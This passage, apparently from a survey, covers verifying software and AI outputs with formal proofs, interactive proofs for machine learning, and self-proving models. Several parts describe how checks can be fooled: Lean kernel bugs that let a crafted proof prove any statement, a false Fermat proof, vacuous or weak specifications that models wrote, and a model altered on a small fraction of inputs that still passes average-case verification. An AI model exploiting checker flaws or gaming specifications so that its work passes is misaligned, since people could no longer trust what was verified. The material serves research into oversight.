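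Appel and Felty also moved the meaning of the machine's instructions out of the generator and into definitions in the logic. In their smallest example, the program is two hexadecimal numbers, 2210 and 4070. The definitions specify that 2210 loads register 2 from the address in register 1, and that 4070 jumps to the address in register 7. Under the policy, the address in register 1 is readable and the address in register 7 is safe to return to. The proof combines these facts with the definitions. Such proofs are longer, but Appel and Felty think the trade is right because a bug on the producer's side cannot endanger the host. Their early version covered only data that a program never changes after creating it.

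### Proofs written by AI models

For years, formal verification was rare because proofs took so much effort to write. AI models can now write both the code and the proof, and de Moura (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that they will need to, since people are adopting AI-written software faster than anyone verifies it. De Moura is the chief architect of Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. Much of the other work uses Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, or Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, a widely used language. Most of these systems run on the producer's side and don't send a proof to a host that distrusts the producer, but they divide the work as proof-carrying code does. The model proposes a program with invariants and other proof steps, and a checker that the model does not control accepts or rejects it.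 zkSecurity describes AI agents that write assembly code and prove it correct in Lean, which is even closer to the 1996 scheme.

Success rates have risen quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with proofs. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 1,000 programming-competition problems in Rust. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) let a model revise its work up to 20 times in response to the verifier's error messages. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the VeriContest problems into Lean and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to prove them.

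| Source | Task | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | code and proof, Dafny | 82% |
| | code and proof, Verus | 44% |
| | code and proof, Lean | 27% |
| Xie and colleagues, May 2026 | proof for given code, Verus, one attempt | 14% |
| Breen and colleagues, June 2026 | missing proof steps, Dafny | 93% |
| | code and proof for competition problems, Dafny | 56% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, October 2026 | proof for given code, Lean | 100% |
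| | proof for given code, Verus, 50 problems with the longest known proofs | 98% |

The 2025 figures count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it.

Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. The jump from 14% is partly due to feedback from the checker, since Xie and colleagues allowed only one attempt, while Serbanuta and colleagues allowed up to 40 checks. Opus 5.5 solved 18 of the 50 hard Verus problems on the first attempt and 49 within ten. It may have seen the published Verus proofs in training, but nobody had written Lean proofs of the 1,325 theorems before. For short programs with a given specification, finding the proof is no longer the bottleneck. Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how well this applies to commercial code, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch.

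Larger programs with proofs are starting to appear. Ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by the blogger kirancodes, reports that a Claude agent attacked the library with 105 million test inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. But the agent found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on. It also found a way to crash the part of the library that reads archive headers, which the ten agents had not proved anything about.

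A capable model may also find a bug in the checker. Release notes for Lean (2026) describe a flaw in its kernel, the small program that checks proofs, which a researcher found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, on 28 July, Lean's developers fixed another flaw, which let a malicious program prove any statement. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, revealed this second flaw. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

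A second, independently written checker helps, but an attacker can target both. The researcher behind the Collatz "disproof" showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, an external checker.

The choice of what to trust matters too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a false proof that Lean accepted because Lean's compiled code did not match its logic. The false proof depends on an optional feature that adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean lists that assumption on request. Serbanuta and colleagues rejected any proof with such an assumption.

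### Proofs of the wrong property

A sound checker still accepts a useless proof if the specification requires too little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes Dafny programs. On one set of problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Dafny had checked properties such as termination but had proved nothing about the programs' answers. The example in the model's prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was not cheating by leaving them out.

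Specifications that do mention the answer can still leave gaps. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) and *Spec-Harness* (2026) both examine specifications that models wrote, while Xie and colleagues checked those in their own benchmark:

| Task | Gap in the specification | Wrong answer it allows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| find pairs with no common divisor above 1 | requires only that the two are not both even | 3 and 6 | *Verus-SpecGym* |
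| swap the case of a letter | a small letter may become any capital | Q for b | *Spec-Harness* |
| find the first and last position of a number in a list, or return −1 | allows other negative positions | −9 and −8 | Xie and colleagues |

These mistakes are not rare. Bursuc and colleagues judged about 9% of the specifications too weak in a sample of their successes. Xie and colleagues tested expert-reviewed postconditions for roughly 1,000 problems on answers known to be wrong, and found 60 that were incomplete. Such tests are a good defence, but they catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to include.

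A model that sees the code while it writes the specification may copy the code's mistakes into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that incorrect programs satisfied. In more than half of these cases, the faulty program had misled the model that wrote the specification, and for GPT-5.5 the share was 82%. If one model writes the program, the specification and the proof, the proof may show only that the program meets a specification containing the same mistakes.

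A specification may also be correct but omit something important. Breen and colleagues ran 127 of their verified programs on the original competition tests. None gave a wrong answer, but 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory, partly because the specifications did not limit time or memory use.

### Why memory safety suits the method

Memory safety avoids most of these problems. The host writes one policy for all programs instead of a new specification for each, so it can examine that policy closely. Whether an address is readable is a fact about the machine, and the host determines it when it allocates memory. Every violation happens at a particular instruction, so the generator can place each condition exactly where it is needed.

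Necula and Lee suggest other policies of the same form, such as requiring a program to release every lock it takes or limiting the resources it uses. A rule against leaking secrets is harder to express because their idealised machine leaves out caches and timing. A program could satisfy any policy about its memory and still reveal a secret through its running time.

A policy about a program's purpose is even harder. The zlib theorem covers every file up to a gigabyte, but a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. A host might also want to forbid programs that steal data, but the same instructions can copy a file for a backup or for a thief. Whether the copying is theft depends on who owns the file and what they agreed to. The host could publish a list of permitted recipients and demand a proof that the program sends files to nobody else, but the proof would be only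 as good as the list. Proposals to demand proofs for an AI's actions in the world face the same difficulty.

An AI model is a program, so a host could require a proof that the model never reads outside its own memory. That proof would not show whether the model's answers are honest. To cover honesty, the policy would need a formula for deception in terms of the model's weights and inputs, and nobody knows how to write one.

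## Verifying that a learned model is close to the best available

A model's error rate, unlike its honesty, has an exact definition, so a prover can make a precise claim about it and a verifier can check the claim.

In the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) gives the example of a company that offers a model for $1,000,000 and reports 80% accuracy on a validation set. The buyer can measure the model's accuracy on its own data, but it is much harder to find out whether 80% is close to the best achievable. The task may be so noisy that no model could do better, or a competent seller might have reached 95%.

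### Learning and its agnostic form

PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", is the standard theory of learning from labelled examples. It starts from an unknown distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a loan application, and y is the correct label, 0 or 1. The error of a model h is the probability that it gets a random example wrong:

L(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y].

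The learner looks for a good model in some fixed class H. In the original form of the theory, at least one model in H makes no errors, and the learner must find a model with error at most ε. It may fail with probability at most δ. The agnostic form drops the assumption that a perfect model exists. If L(H) is the lowest error that models in the class can reach, the learner must find an h with

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

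The number of examples this takes depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. For example, the class of models that approve applicants above some credit score cut-off has d = 1. These models can label any one score either way, but none of them can approve the lower of two scores and reject the higher. For a fixed δ, an agnostic learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples.

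### What the verifier has to establish

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, introduced PAC verification. The verifier draws some labelled examples of its own, exchanges messages with the prover, and either outputs a model or rejects. Two conditions must hold for every distribution that the protocol covers:

- Completeness: with the honest prover, the verifier ends up with a model satisfying L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
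- Soundness: with any prover, the verifier accepts a model with a higher error with probability at most δ.

The verifier and the honest prover must also run in polynomial time. In the example, the seller is the prover and the buyer is the verifier. The protocol is worth using only if the buyer needs fewer examples, or examples that are easier to obtain, than it would need to train a model itself.

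PAC verification checks how well the model performs on D, regardless of how the seller obtained it. A proof that the seller ran the promised training program would not show that the model performs well, because the program may have run on skewed data, or run correctly and still produced a poor model.

If the buyer knows that some model in the class makes almost no errors, they can test the seller's model on about 1/ε² examples and accept it if its error is clearly below ε. This number does not depend on d, so learning can require arbitrarily many times more examples than checking. In the agnostic case, where the buyer lacks this knowledge, they can still measure the model's error to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, using about 740 examples. But a model with a measured error of 15% could be excellent or very poor compared with the rest of its class, so the buyer also needs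 evidence that no other model in the class does much better.

### A certificate that every model errs

For some classes, a single message from the seller can supply this evidence. Suppose a bank approves every applicant whose credit score, between 0 and 1, reaches some cut-off. The seller proposes a cut-off and points to two groups of applicants:

- A: those who score below a and would repay
- B: those who score b or more and would default, where b is at least a.

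A cut-off below a approves everyone in B, and any other cut-off rejects everyone in A, so the bank gets one whole group wrong either way. If each group makes up 10% of applicants, every cut-off misjudges at least 10% of them, and the buyer can check the groups' sizes on its own sample. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a certificate of loss.

The certified minimum error may be only half the true minimum, so the buyer must accept any model with up to about twice the certified error to ensure that an honest seller can pass. This lets a dishonest seller pass with a worse model than the best available. Suppose 10% of applicants score below 0.4 and would repay, 10% score between 0.4 and 0.5 and would default, and everyone else scores higher and would repay. Approving everybody gives an error of 10%. Approving only applicants who score at least 0.4 gives an error of 20%, but this model still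 passes because the certified minimum is 10%.

For one cut-off, checking takes about as many examples as learning. Checking takes fewer examples than learning when the class has d separate cut-offs, as if each of the bank's d branches had its own. The certificate then lists two groups for each branch, with their sizes. Estimating every size separately would take on the order of d examples, but the buyer only needs to know whether the whole list is right. A method called identity testing can establish that with about √d examples.

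To see where the square root comes from, suppose a prover claims that examples fall evenly into k groups, but half of the groups actually occur at 1 + ε times the claimed frequency and the other half at 1 − ε times.

1. Two random examples fall into the same group with probability 1/k if the claim is true, and (1 + ε²)/k if it is false.
2. A sample of m examples contains about m²/2 pairs. The verifier therefore expects about m²/2k matches if the claim is true and an extra ε²m²/2k if it is false.
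3. The number of matches varies by chance by about m/√(2k). The extra matches stand out once m is larger than about √(2k)/ε².

The verifier learns that the list is wrong without learning which groups are wrong. Testers for uneven lists are more complicated, but the number of samples they need also grows with the square root of the number of groups.

With ε and δ fixed, the buyer in Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol needs about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, while learning takes on the order of d. Even a learner that is allowed twice the minimum error needs at least about d/log d examples, so the looser guarantee does not explain the saving. However, an honest seller uses on the order of d³ examples in the protocol, far more than it would need just to learn a good model.

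### Catching a prover with better access to the data

Sometimes the seller has a better kind of data than the buyer, not just more of it. Suppose inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the label is a fixed function f of the input. The seller can look up the label of any input it chooses, as a laboratory can choose which experiments to run, while the buyer sees labels only for random inputs.

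Goldwasser and colleagues study functions built from parities. A parity equals 1 if an odd number of the bits at some chosen positions in the string are 1. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, once 0 and 1 are rewritten as 1 and −1. A function is Fourier-sparse if only a few of the weights are non-zero. This broad class includes decision trees and several kinds of small circuit.

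The buyer can estimate the weight of any one parity from random examples. But with n = 100 there are about 10^30 parities, and researchers widely believe that no efficient method can find the heavy ones from random examples alone. The seller could send a list of the heavy parities. The buyer could rule out extra entries by estimating each weight itself, but it could not tell whether a heavy one was missing.

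The buyer therefore does the search itself, using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. To find out whether a heavy parity depends on position i, the algorithm flips bit i in many inputs and takes a majority vote on whether the parity changes. This requires labels for chosen inputs, which only the seller can provide. The buyer asks for them in a way that hides some questions whose answers it already knows:

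1. It takes a few random examples, secretly picks a position i*, and flips that bit in each example.
2. It considers all the inputs it can make by adding these flipped examples together bit by bit, and sends the seller a random set of building blocks for them.
3. For every input in this collection and every position i, the seller must give the label of the input with bit i flipped.
4. Flipping bit i* turns the altered examples back into the originals, so the buyer's own examples are among the inputs that the seller has labelled. The buyer rejects if any of these labels is wrong.

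The seller cannot tell which position the buyer picked or which labels the buyer knows, so it cannot lie only on questions the buyer can't check. Suppose the seller lies about more than a fraction τ/4 of the labels for some position, where τ is the smallest weight the buyer cares about. The buyer has a 1/n chance of having picked that position, and then at least a τ/4 chance of catching a lie. Each round therefore exposes the seller with probability at least τ/(4n). Rarer lies matter little, because the majority votes can be correct despite them.

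For n = 100, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the chance of exposure is at least 1 in 4,000 per round. The protocol then uses about 27,000 rounds with 26 fresh examples each, or roughly 690,000 in total, which is far fewer than the 10^30 parities. But the seller also has to provide about 180 trillion labels, and the buyer has to process them, so a protocol that runs in polynomial time can still be far from practical.

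In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) gave a protocol for finding the t heaviest parities to within ε. The number of examples the buyer needs is polynomial in t/ε and does not depend on n. They also gave protocols for functions that depend on only k of the n bits, using on the order of 2^k examples, and for AC⁰[2], a class of shallow circuits that nobody knows how to learn efficiently from random examples alone. For the circuits, the model's error may exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with log n. All these protocols assume that every input is equally likely, which is not true of loan applications or questions to a chatbot.

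### How much cheaper checking can be

For some classes, checking a model is hardly easier than learning one. Goldwasser and colleagues construct such a class over 2d² inputs, in which every model labels half of the inputs 1 and the other half 0. In the hard case, the correct label is always 1, so every model is wrong on half of the inputs. The best model is the one whose mislabeled inputs occur least often.

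To recognise that model, the buyer has to know which inputs are common. With far fewer than d examples, it will rarely see the same input twice, so it cannot distinguish data spread evenly over all the inputs from data confined to half of them. If the data were evenly spread, every model in the class would be equally good, and the buyer would have to accept whichever one the seller offered. A dishonest seller can therefore act as if the data were evenly spread. The buyer needs on the order of d examples to rule this out, and learning takes about the same number, up to a logarithmic factor. The result assumes that the buyer insists on a model from the class. Otherwise, the buyer could use the rule "always answer 1", which never errs.

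Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved a limit for every class. If the VC dimension is d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, compared with d/ε² for learning. Ignoring constants, the numbers are:

| d | ε | Examples to learn | Minimum to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 million | 10,000 |
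| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 million | 1 million |
| 1 trillion | 0.01 | 10^16 | 10 billion |

The minimum in the second row is 2,700 with the constants in their proof, which allows the verifier to fail a third of the time. The last row shows the rough scale for large neural networks, whose VC dimension usually grows at least as fast as their number of weights.

The proof uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In one situation, the labels are coin flips, so every model is wrong half the time. In another, the labels match a hidden model in the class slightly more than half the time, so that model does better than the rest. A dishonest prover in the second situation can behave exactly as an honest one would in the first. The verifier can detect the difference only by drawing some inputs more than once and finding that the repeated draws have the same label more often than coin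 flips would. This again requires counting matches, so the bound has the same form as the one for an identity test.

The argument relies on labels that are partly random. Gur and colleagues show that if the label is always a fixed function of the input, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class. The honest prover may then need an impractical amount of computation, and they conclude that the problem is trivial unless the honest prover must be efficient.

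### Checking a summary of the data

Mutreja and Shafer also found a protocol that needs only about √d examples and does not allow twice the minimum error. It applies to a class of models that each answer 1 on up to d intervals between 0 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. The intervals might be the temperature ranges in which a machine works properly.

1. The seller divides the line into 12d/ε pieces that contain equal shares of the data. For each piece, it sends the share of all examples that fall there with label 0 and the share with label 1.
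2. The buyer checks that the claimed shares give every piece the same total. It then uses an identity test to compare the whole summary with its own examples.
3. If the summary passes, the buyer works out the best set of intervals from it.

The summary does not show where in a piece the examples lie, but this matters only if an interval begins or ends inside that piece. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, there are 1,200 pieces and at most 20 endpoints, so the missing detail affects at most 1.7% of the data.

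The identity test needs about √d/ε^2.5 examples, or 32,000 for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) reduced this to √d/ε², which is 10,000 and matches the lower bound. The paper also gave a protocol for models made of k separate rectangles. The number of examples it needs grows as k^(6/7) times a power of log k. For 10,000 rectangles in two dimensions, k^(6/7) is about 2,700, but the logarithmic factor is about 85 and cancels the saving, so the protocol has an advantage only for much larger k.

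### Verifying the result of an algorithm

Neural networks and many other practical methods come with no proof that they find a model close to the best in a class. Mutreja and Shafer therefore propose that the model's error instead be at most ε above the average error of some named algorithm. They use the average over many runs because the buyer never sees the data from the seller's run.

Their protocol covers statistical query algorithms, which use data only by asking for averages, such as the share of patients over 60 who have a disease. The buyer runs the algorithm and passes each batch of questions to the seller, then uses an identity test to check the answers. If a batch divides the population into s groups and the answers have to be accurate to within τ, the buyer needs about √s/τ² examples, up to logarithmic factors. Three yes-or-no questions create at most eight groups, but 30 can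 create about a billion, so the method works best when the questions in a batch overlap heavily.

Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, removed the need for a conversation. The seller publishes the model with the answers to all k of the algorithm's questions, and any user can check the answers against their own data. The seller needs about √k/τ² examples, because the algorithm chooses each question based on earlier answers and can easily overfit a sample it uses repeatedly. The user's sample had no influence on the questions, so the user can check all the answers with one sample of about log(k)/τ² examples. For a million questions and τ = 0.01, the seller needs roughly 10 million examples and the user needs 140,000, ignoring constants.

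Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can be written in this form. But the user has to repeat the algorithm's computation, which takes roughly as long as the original run. The certificate reduces the amount of data the user needs, but it does little for a buyer who cannot afford the computing power to train a large model.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) applies the same approach to data attribution, which estimates how much individual training examples influence a model. The verifier recomputes a small random part of the prover's work, which reduces the verifier's computation from about 1/ε³ to about 1/ε².

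### Verifying a score or a comparison

A buyer may want a model that meets a fixed standard, such as at least 95% of its outputs being harmless, and not care whether it is close to the best in some class. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) consider claims about a model's average score. Let g be the gap between scores that the buyer should accept and scores that it must reject. The buyer needs about 1/g² fresh inputs but must grade the model's outputs on only about 1/g of them. For a gap of one percentage point, that is 10,000 inputs and 100 grades, ignoring constants.

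In the simplest version, the seller grades all 10,000 outputs and the buyer regrades a random sample. If the seller has falsified 1% of the grades, a buyer who checks 100 outputs will miss every false grade 37% of the time, and one who checks 500 will miss them all less than 1% of the time. The buyer can therefore grade far fewer outputs than the seller, which is useful when experts have to do the grading.

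However, honest graders also disagree. Couteau and colleagues can allow for this only if the gap is more than twice the average disagreement. If two graders give opposite verdicts on 3% of outputs, the gap must exceed six percentage points. The buyer then could not rely on the protocol to tell a 95% harmless model from a 90% harmless one. The seller also must not train on the buyer's inputs or alter the model after the buyer collects them.

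*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) lets the buyer consult two competing provers to decide which of two models is better. Both provers report the models' answers and the correct labels on the same random inputs. If the reports differ, the buyer checks one disputed value itself and trusts whichever prover was right about it. The buyer may therefore need only one laboratory experiment, but it has to assume that at least one prover is honest. That assumption would be hard to defend if both provers were copies of the same AI model.

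### Limits of an average-case guarantee

A model that passes PAC verification can still be inaccurate. If the best model in the class errs 30% of the time and ε is 0.1, a model that errs 40% of the time meets the definition. The buyer can discover the 40% error rate with its own test, but a seller that chooses the class can pick a weak one and truthfully prove that its model is close to the best in that class. The buyer should therefore choose the class. A broader class makes the comparison more demanding, but it has a larger d and takes more work to check.

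The guarantee also applies only to the distribution from which the buyer drew its examples. If that distribution later changes so that the probability of any event shifts by at most Δ, the model's error can rise by Δ while the lowest error in the class falls by Δ. The model may then be as much as ε + 2Δ worse than the best in the class. With ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.05, the maximum gap doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points.

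Ngo and Kim's certificates help somewhat because users can recheck them on new data, even if the seller trained the model on a different kind of data. But users can't check them on future data in advance. Bun and colleagues address protocols that assume a particular distribution of inputs, such as the uniform distribution. In their "testable verification", an honest prover may fail if the assumption is false, but no prover can get a poor model accepted. This protects the buyer if the assumption is wrong at the time of the check, but not if the distribution changes later.

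The most serious limit for safety is that a model can pass verification while giving harmful answers on a small fraction of inputs. Suppose a model equals the best in its class, and someone then changes its answers on 1% of inputs. With ε = 0.1, the altered model still meets the definition whatever the new answers are, so the verifier is right to accept it. Certificates for single answers avoid this problem because they do not average over inputs.

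A buyer could try to count catastrophic errors more heavily than ordinary ones. Mutreja and Shafer's definition allows other measures of loss, but their values must lie between 0 and 1. A catastrophe on one input in a million therefore adds at most one in a million to the average loss. Detecting such a small difference would require ε to be about as small, and for d = 10,000 the lower bound for PAC verification would then be about 10^14 examples.

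The buyer needs far fewer examples if it knows that a model in the class never fails, because it can then reject a model at the first failure. A few million random examples would probably reveal a failure that occurs once in a million inputs. Competing provers cannot reduce the number of examples much further. Canetti and colleagues prove that a buyer who wants an error margin of η needs at least about 1/η correctly labelled examples, unless it can both choose which inputs to label and obtain information about the distribution beyond its own sample. For a margin of one in a billion, the minimum is about a billion labelled examples.

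## Proving each answer to a fixed verifier

PAC verification certifies a model's average error. Amit and colleagues instead make the model prove each answer. Their self-proving model answers a question and then tries to convince a verifier that the answer is correct. People design the verifier and prove it sound beforehand, and training never changes it.

### What the user can rely on

The definition needs a correct answer for every input x, a distribution μ of inputs, and a verifier V with soundness error s. A model's verifiability is the probability that it convinces V:

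ver = Pr[V accepts the model's answer to x], with x drawn from μ.

A model is β-self-proving if its verifiability is at least β. Developers can measure verifiability without an answer key, because it depends only on V's decisions. V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so a β-self-proving model answers correctly with probability at least β − s.

Soundness holds for every input and every prover, whereas verifiability is a property of one model and holds only on average over μ. Classical completeness would require the model to prove the correct answer on every input, which is too much to expect of a neural network.

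Because of this asymmetry, the user can see when training has failed. Suppose a model learns to prove its answers about the greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, and a user then asks about numbers in the millions. The model may fail to prove most of its answers, but V will still reject the wrong ones. By contrast, a guarantee about average error would stop applying, and the user would get no warning.

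After a rejection, the user can ask again or try another model. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.6, at least one of three attempts succeeds about 94% of the time. In practice, the model may fail on the same question every time. Each attempt also gives a wrong answer another chance to be accepted, so with k attempts the probability of accepting one can be as high as ks.

### Learning from accepted transcripts

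Amit and colleagues' first training method, Transcript Learning, uses examples of successful proofs. A transcript contains the answer, the verifier's questions and the prover's replies. For the numbers 252 and 198, the transcript contains only the answer 18 and the coefficients 4 and −5, because the gcd verifier asks no questions.

The model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Let α₁, …, α_C be the probabilities it gives to the C tokens that the prover contributes to an accepted transcript. The model reproduces all of them with probability α₁ × … × α_C. The average of this product over inputs and transcripts is the agreement, A. Training climbs the gradient of A, which for a single transcript is

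(α₁ × … × α_C) × (∇log α₁ + … + ∇log α_C).

Agreement is never higher than verifiability, since the verifier accepts every transcript in the training data. Agreement can be much lower, because one claim may have many proofs. The coefficients 15 and −19 also prove that the gcd of 252 and 198 is 18, but a model that gives them disagrees with the example above.

The method needs a supply of accepted transcripts. If the proof system is doubly efficient, developers can run the honest prover to produce them. Otherwise, they may be able to work backwards from the proof to the question. Suppose the model should output large primes p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is generally hard, but a developer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 7 + 1 = 43, which is prime. However, questions made this way may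 differ from the ones users ask, and the model may learn the quirks of the construction.

Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning reaches an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε under four conditions:

- A is a concave function of the model's parameters, so training cannot get stuck on a lower peak.
- The gradient of any token's log-probability has length at most L.
- Some setting of the parameters, with length less than B, has agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
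- The transcript has at most C tokens.

The number of examples needed is then 4C²B²L²/ε². A proof twice as long needs four times as many examples, which is a reason to prefer proof systems with short messages.

Concavity does not hold for neural networks in general, as Amit and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem is not a guarantee about real training. The condition on agreement also requires examples that nearly always use the same proof for the same question. If each example's proof is picked at random from two valid ones, even a perfect model matches the examples only half the time.

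In annotated Transcript Learning, the examples also show how the prover found the proof. For 252 and 198, the extended Euclidean algorithm produces these numbers:

| Remainder | Multiple of 252 in it | Multiple of 198 in it |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 1 | −1 |
| 36 | −3 | 4 |
| 18 | 4 | −5 |

The annotation lists remainders, quotients and the coefficients of the first number, up to a fixed number of steps. The model learns to write these steps before its final coefficients. A simple program then removes the steps, so the verifier receives only the proof.

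### Learning from the verifier's decisions

Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback rewards the model for accepted certificates and needs no example proofs. Amit and colleagues prove that the average change to the model's parameters points in the direction that increases verifiability fastest. They do not prove that the method converges, because convergence is difficult to prove for this kind of reinforcement learning.

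How much the model can learn depends on how often it already succeeds. In a batch of 2,048 questions, a model with a verifiability of 48% produces about 980 accepted proofs to learn from. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would usually go hundreds of batches without producing one.

### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues tested the methods on a small language model with 6.3 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on gcd problems alone. They drew the numbers from 1 to 10,000 so that each order of magnitude was equally likely, and wrote them in base 210. Training took 100,000 steps with 1,024 examples in each, drawn repeatedly from a fixed dataset. (The paper gives the dataset's size as about a million examples in one place and about 10 million in another.) They then tested each model on 1,000 new pairs:

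| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model that learned only answers was the most accurate, with two errors in 1,000 answers, but a user could not tell which two were wrong. The annotated model made 14 errors. The verifier rejected all 14, along with 26 correct answers that the model failed to prove. It accepted the other 960, so the user could be certain that those were correct.

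Verifier feedback worked, but it took four million steps and more than a month on one graphics processor, whereas a run with annotations took about 75 minutes. Amit and colleagues report a final figure of 79.3% in their text, which differs from the figure in their table by less than the sampling error on 1,000 pairs. They also report starting points of both 40% and 48%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

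The models learned something that carried over to longer problems, because every model proved more answers than it could have by only copying out the steps of the Euclidean algorithm. With copying alone, a model trained on annotations of at most T steps could prove only the answers that the algorithm reaches within T steps. The choice of base mattered less. Across 68 bases, those with more distinct prime factors gave higher verifiability, but only by a few percentage points.

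The experiment shows that getting the right answer and proving it are separate skills, and that a model can learn both. It provides little evidence about harder tasks, because a fast algorithm already computes greatest common divisors and their proofs, so the developers could generate as many correct examples as they wanted.

### One checker for all of mathematics

Amit and colleagues consider it a limitation that each model in this scheme learns only one task, with its own verifier. The proof checker Lean, however, can serve as the verifier for any claim stated in its language. A model that writes Lean proofs is a self-proving model whose single message to the verifier is the proof.

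Such models now prove results in research mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

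Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is consistent with Lean code reducing errors, but three papers are weak evidence. If Lean code made no difference to the chance of an error, all three would still lack it about one time in six.

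Lean code alone doesn't show that Lean has checked a paper's main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, Xena found that the code did not state the main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem.

Writing formal proofs used to take a great deal of labor. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming (Langley, 2026, *We have proof automation now*). OpenAI needed 17 hours to verify its 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in Lean. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that doing this by hand would have taken 132,800 person-hours, assuming 40 hours for a textbook page and 20 times as much for a page of research. Even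 if that estimate is ten times too high, the work would have taken one person more than six years. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use to verify their own papers.

Checking a proof takes less computation than producing one, but the largest proofs can still require a lot of memory to check. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. According to the Xena post, an attempt to compile it ran out of memory, and compilation succeeded only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This is awkward because the verifier is not supposed to depend on the prover.

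Unlike the 2^−k of an interactive proof, Lean's soundness depends on the absence of exploitable bugs, and AI models found some in the summer of 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the four additional proof checkers that Lean's developers added in response. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche if the set theory behind it is consistent and Lean's official checker correctly accepted the proof. Compiler bugs could still cause errors, so the developers also made a version in Rust. Con-leche checks the 2.5 million lines of Lean's mathematical library in about 100 seconds, but de Moura says that the current method of rechecking proofs with separate checkers does not scale to the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

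### When the answer depends on people

Lean cannot check a claim that nobody can state formally. Suppose a model writes a contract with 1,000 clauses and claims that a competent lawyer would approve every one. The lawyer is an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can consult but cannot derive itself. A database or the web can also be an oracle. The verifier could settle the claim by consulting the lawyer on all 1,000 clauses, but the aim is to use the model's help so that it needs to consult the lawyer on only a few.

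The protocols behind IP = PSPACE do not provide this, because they need a complete mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for a lawyer's judgement. A proof system "relativises" if it still works when the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers an interactive proof relevant to AI safety only if it relativises.

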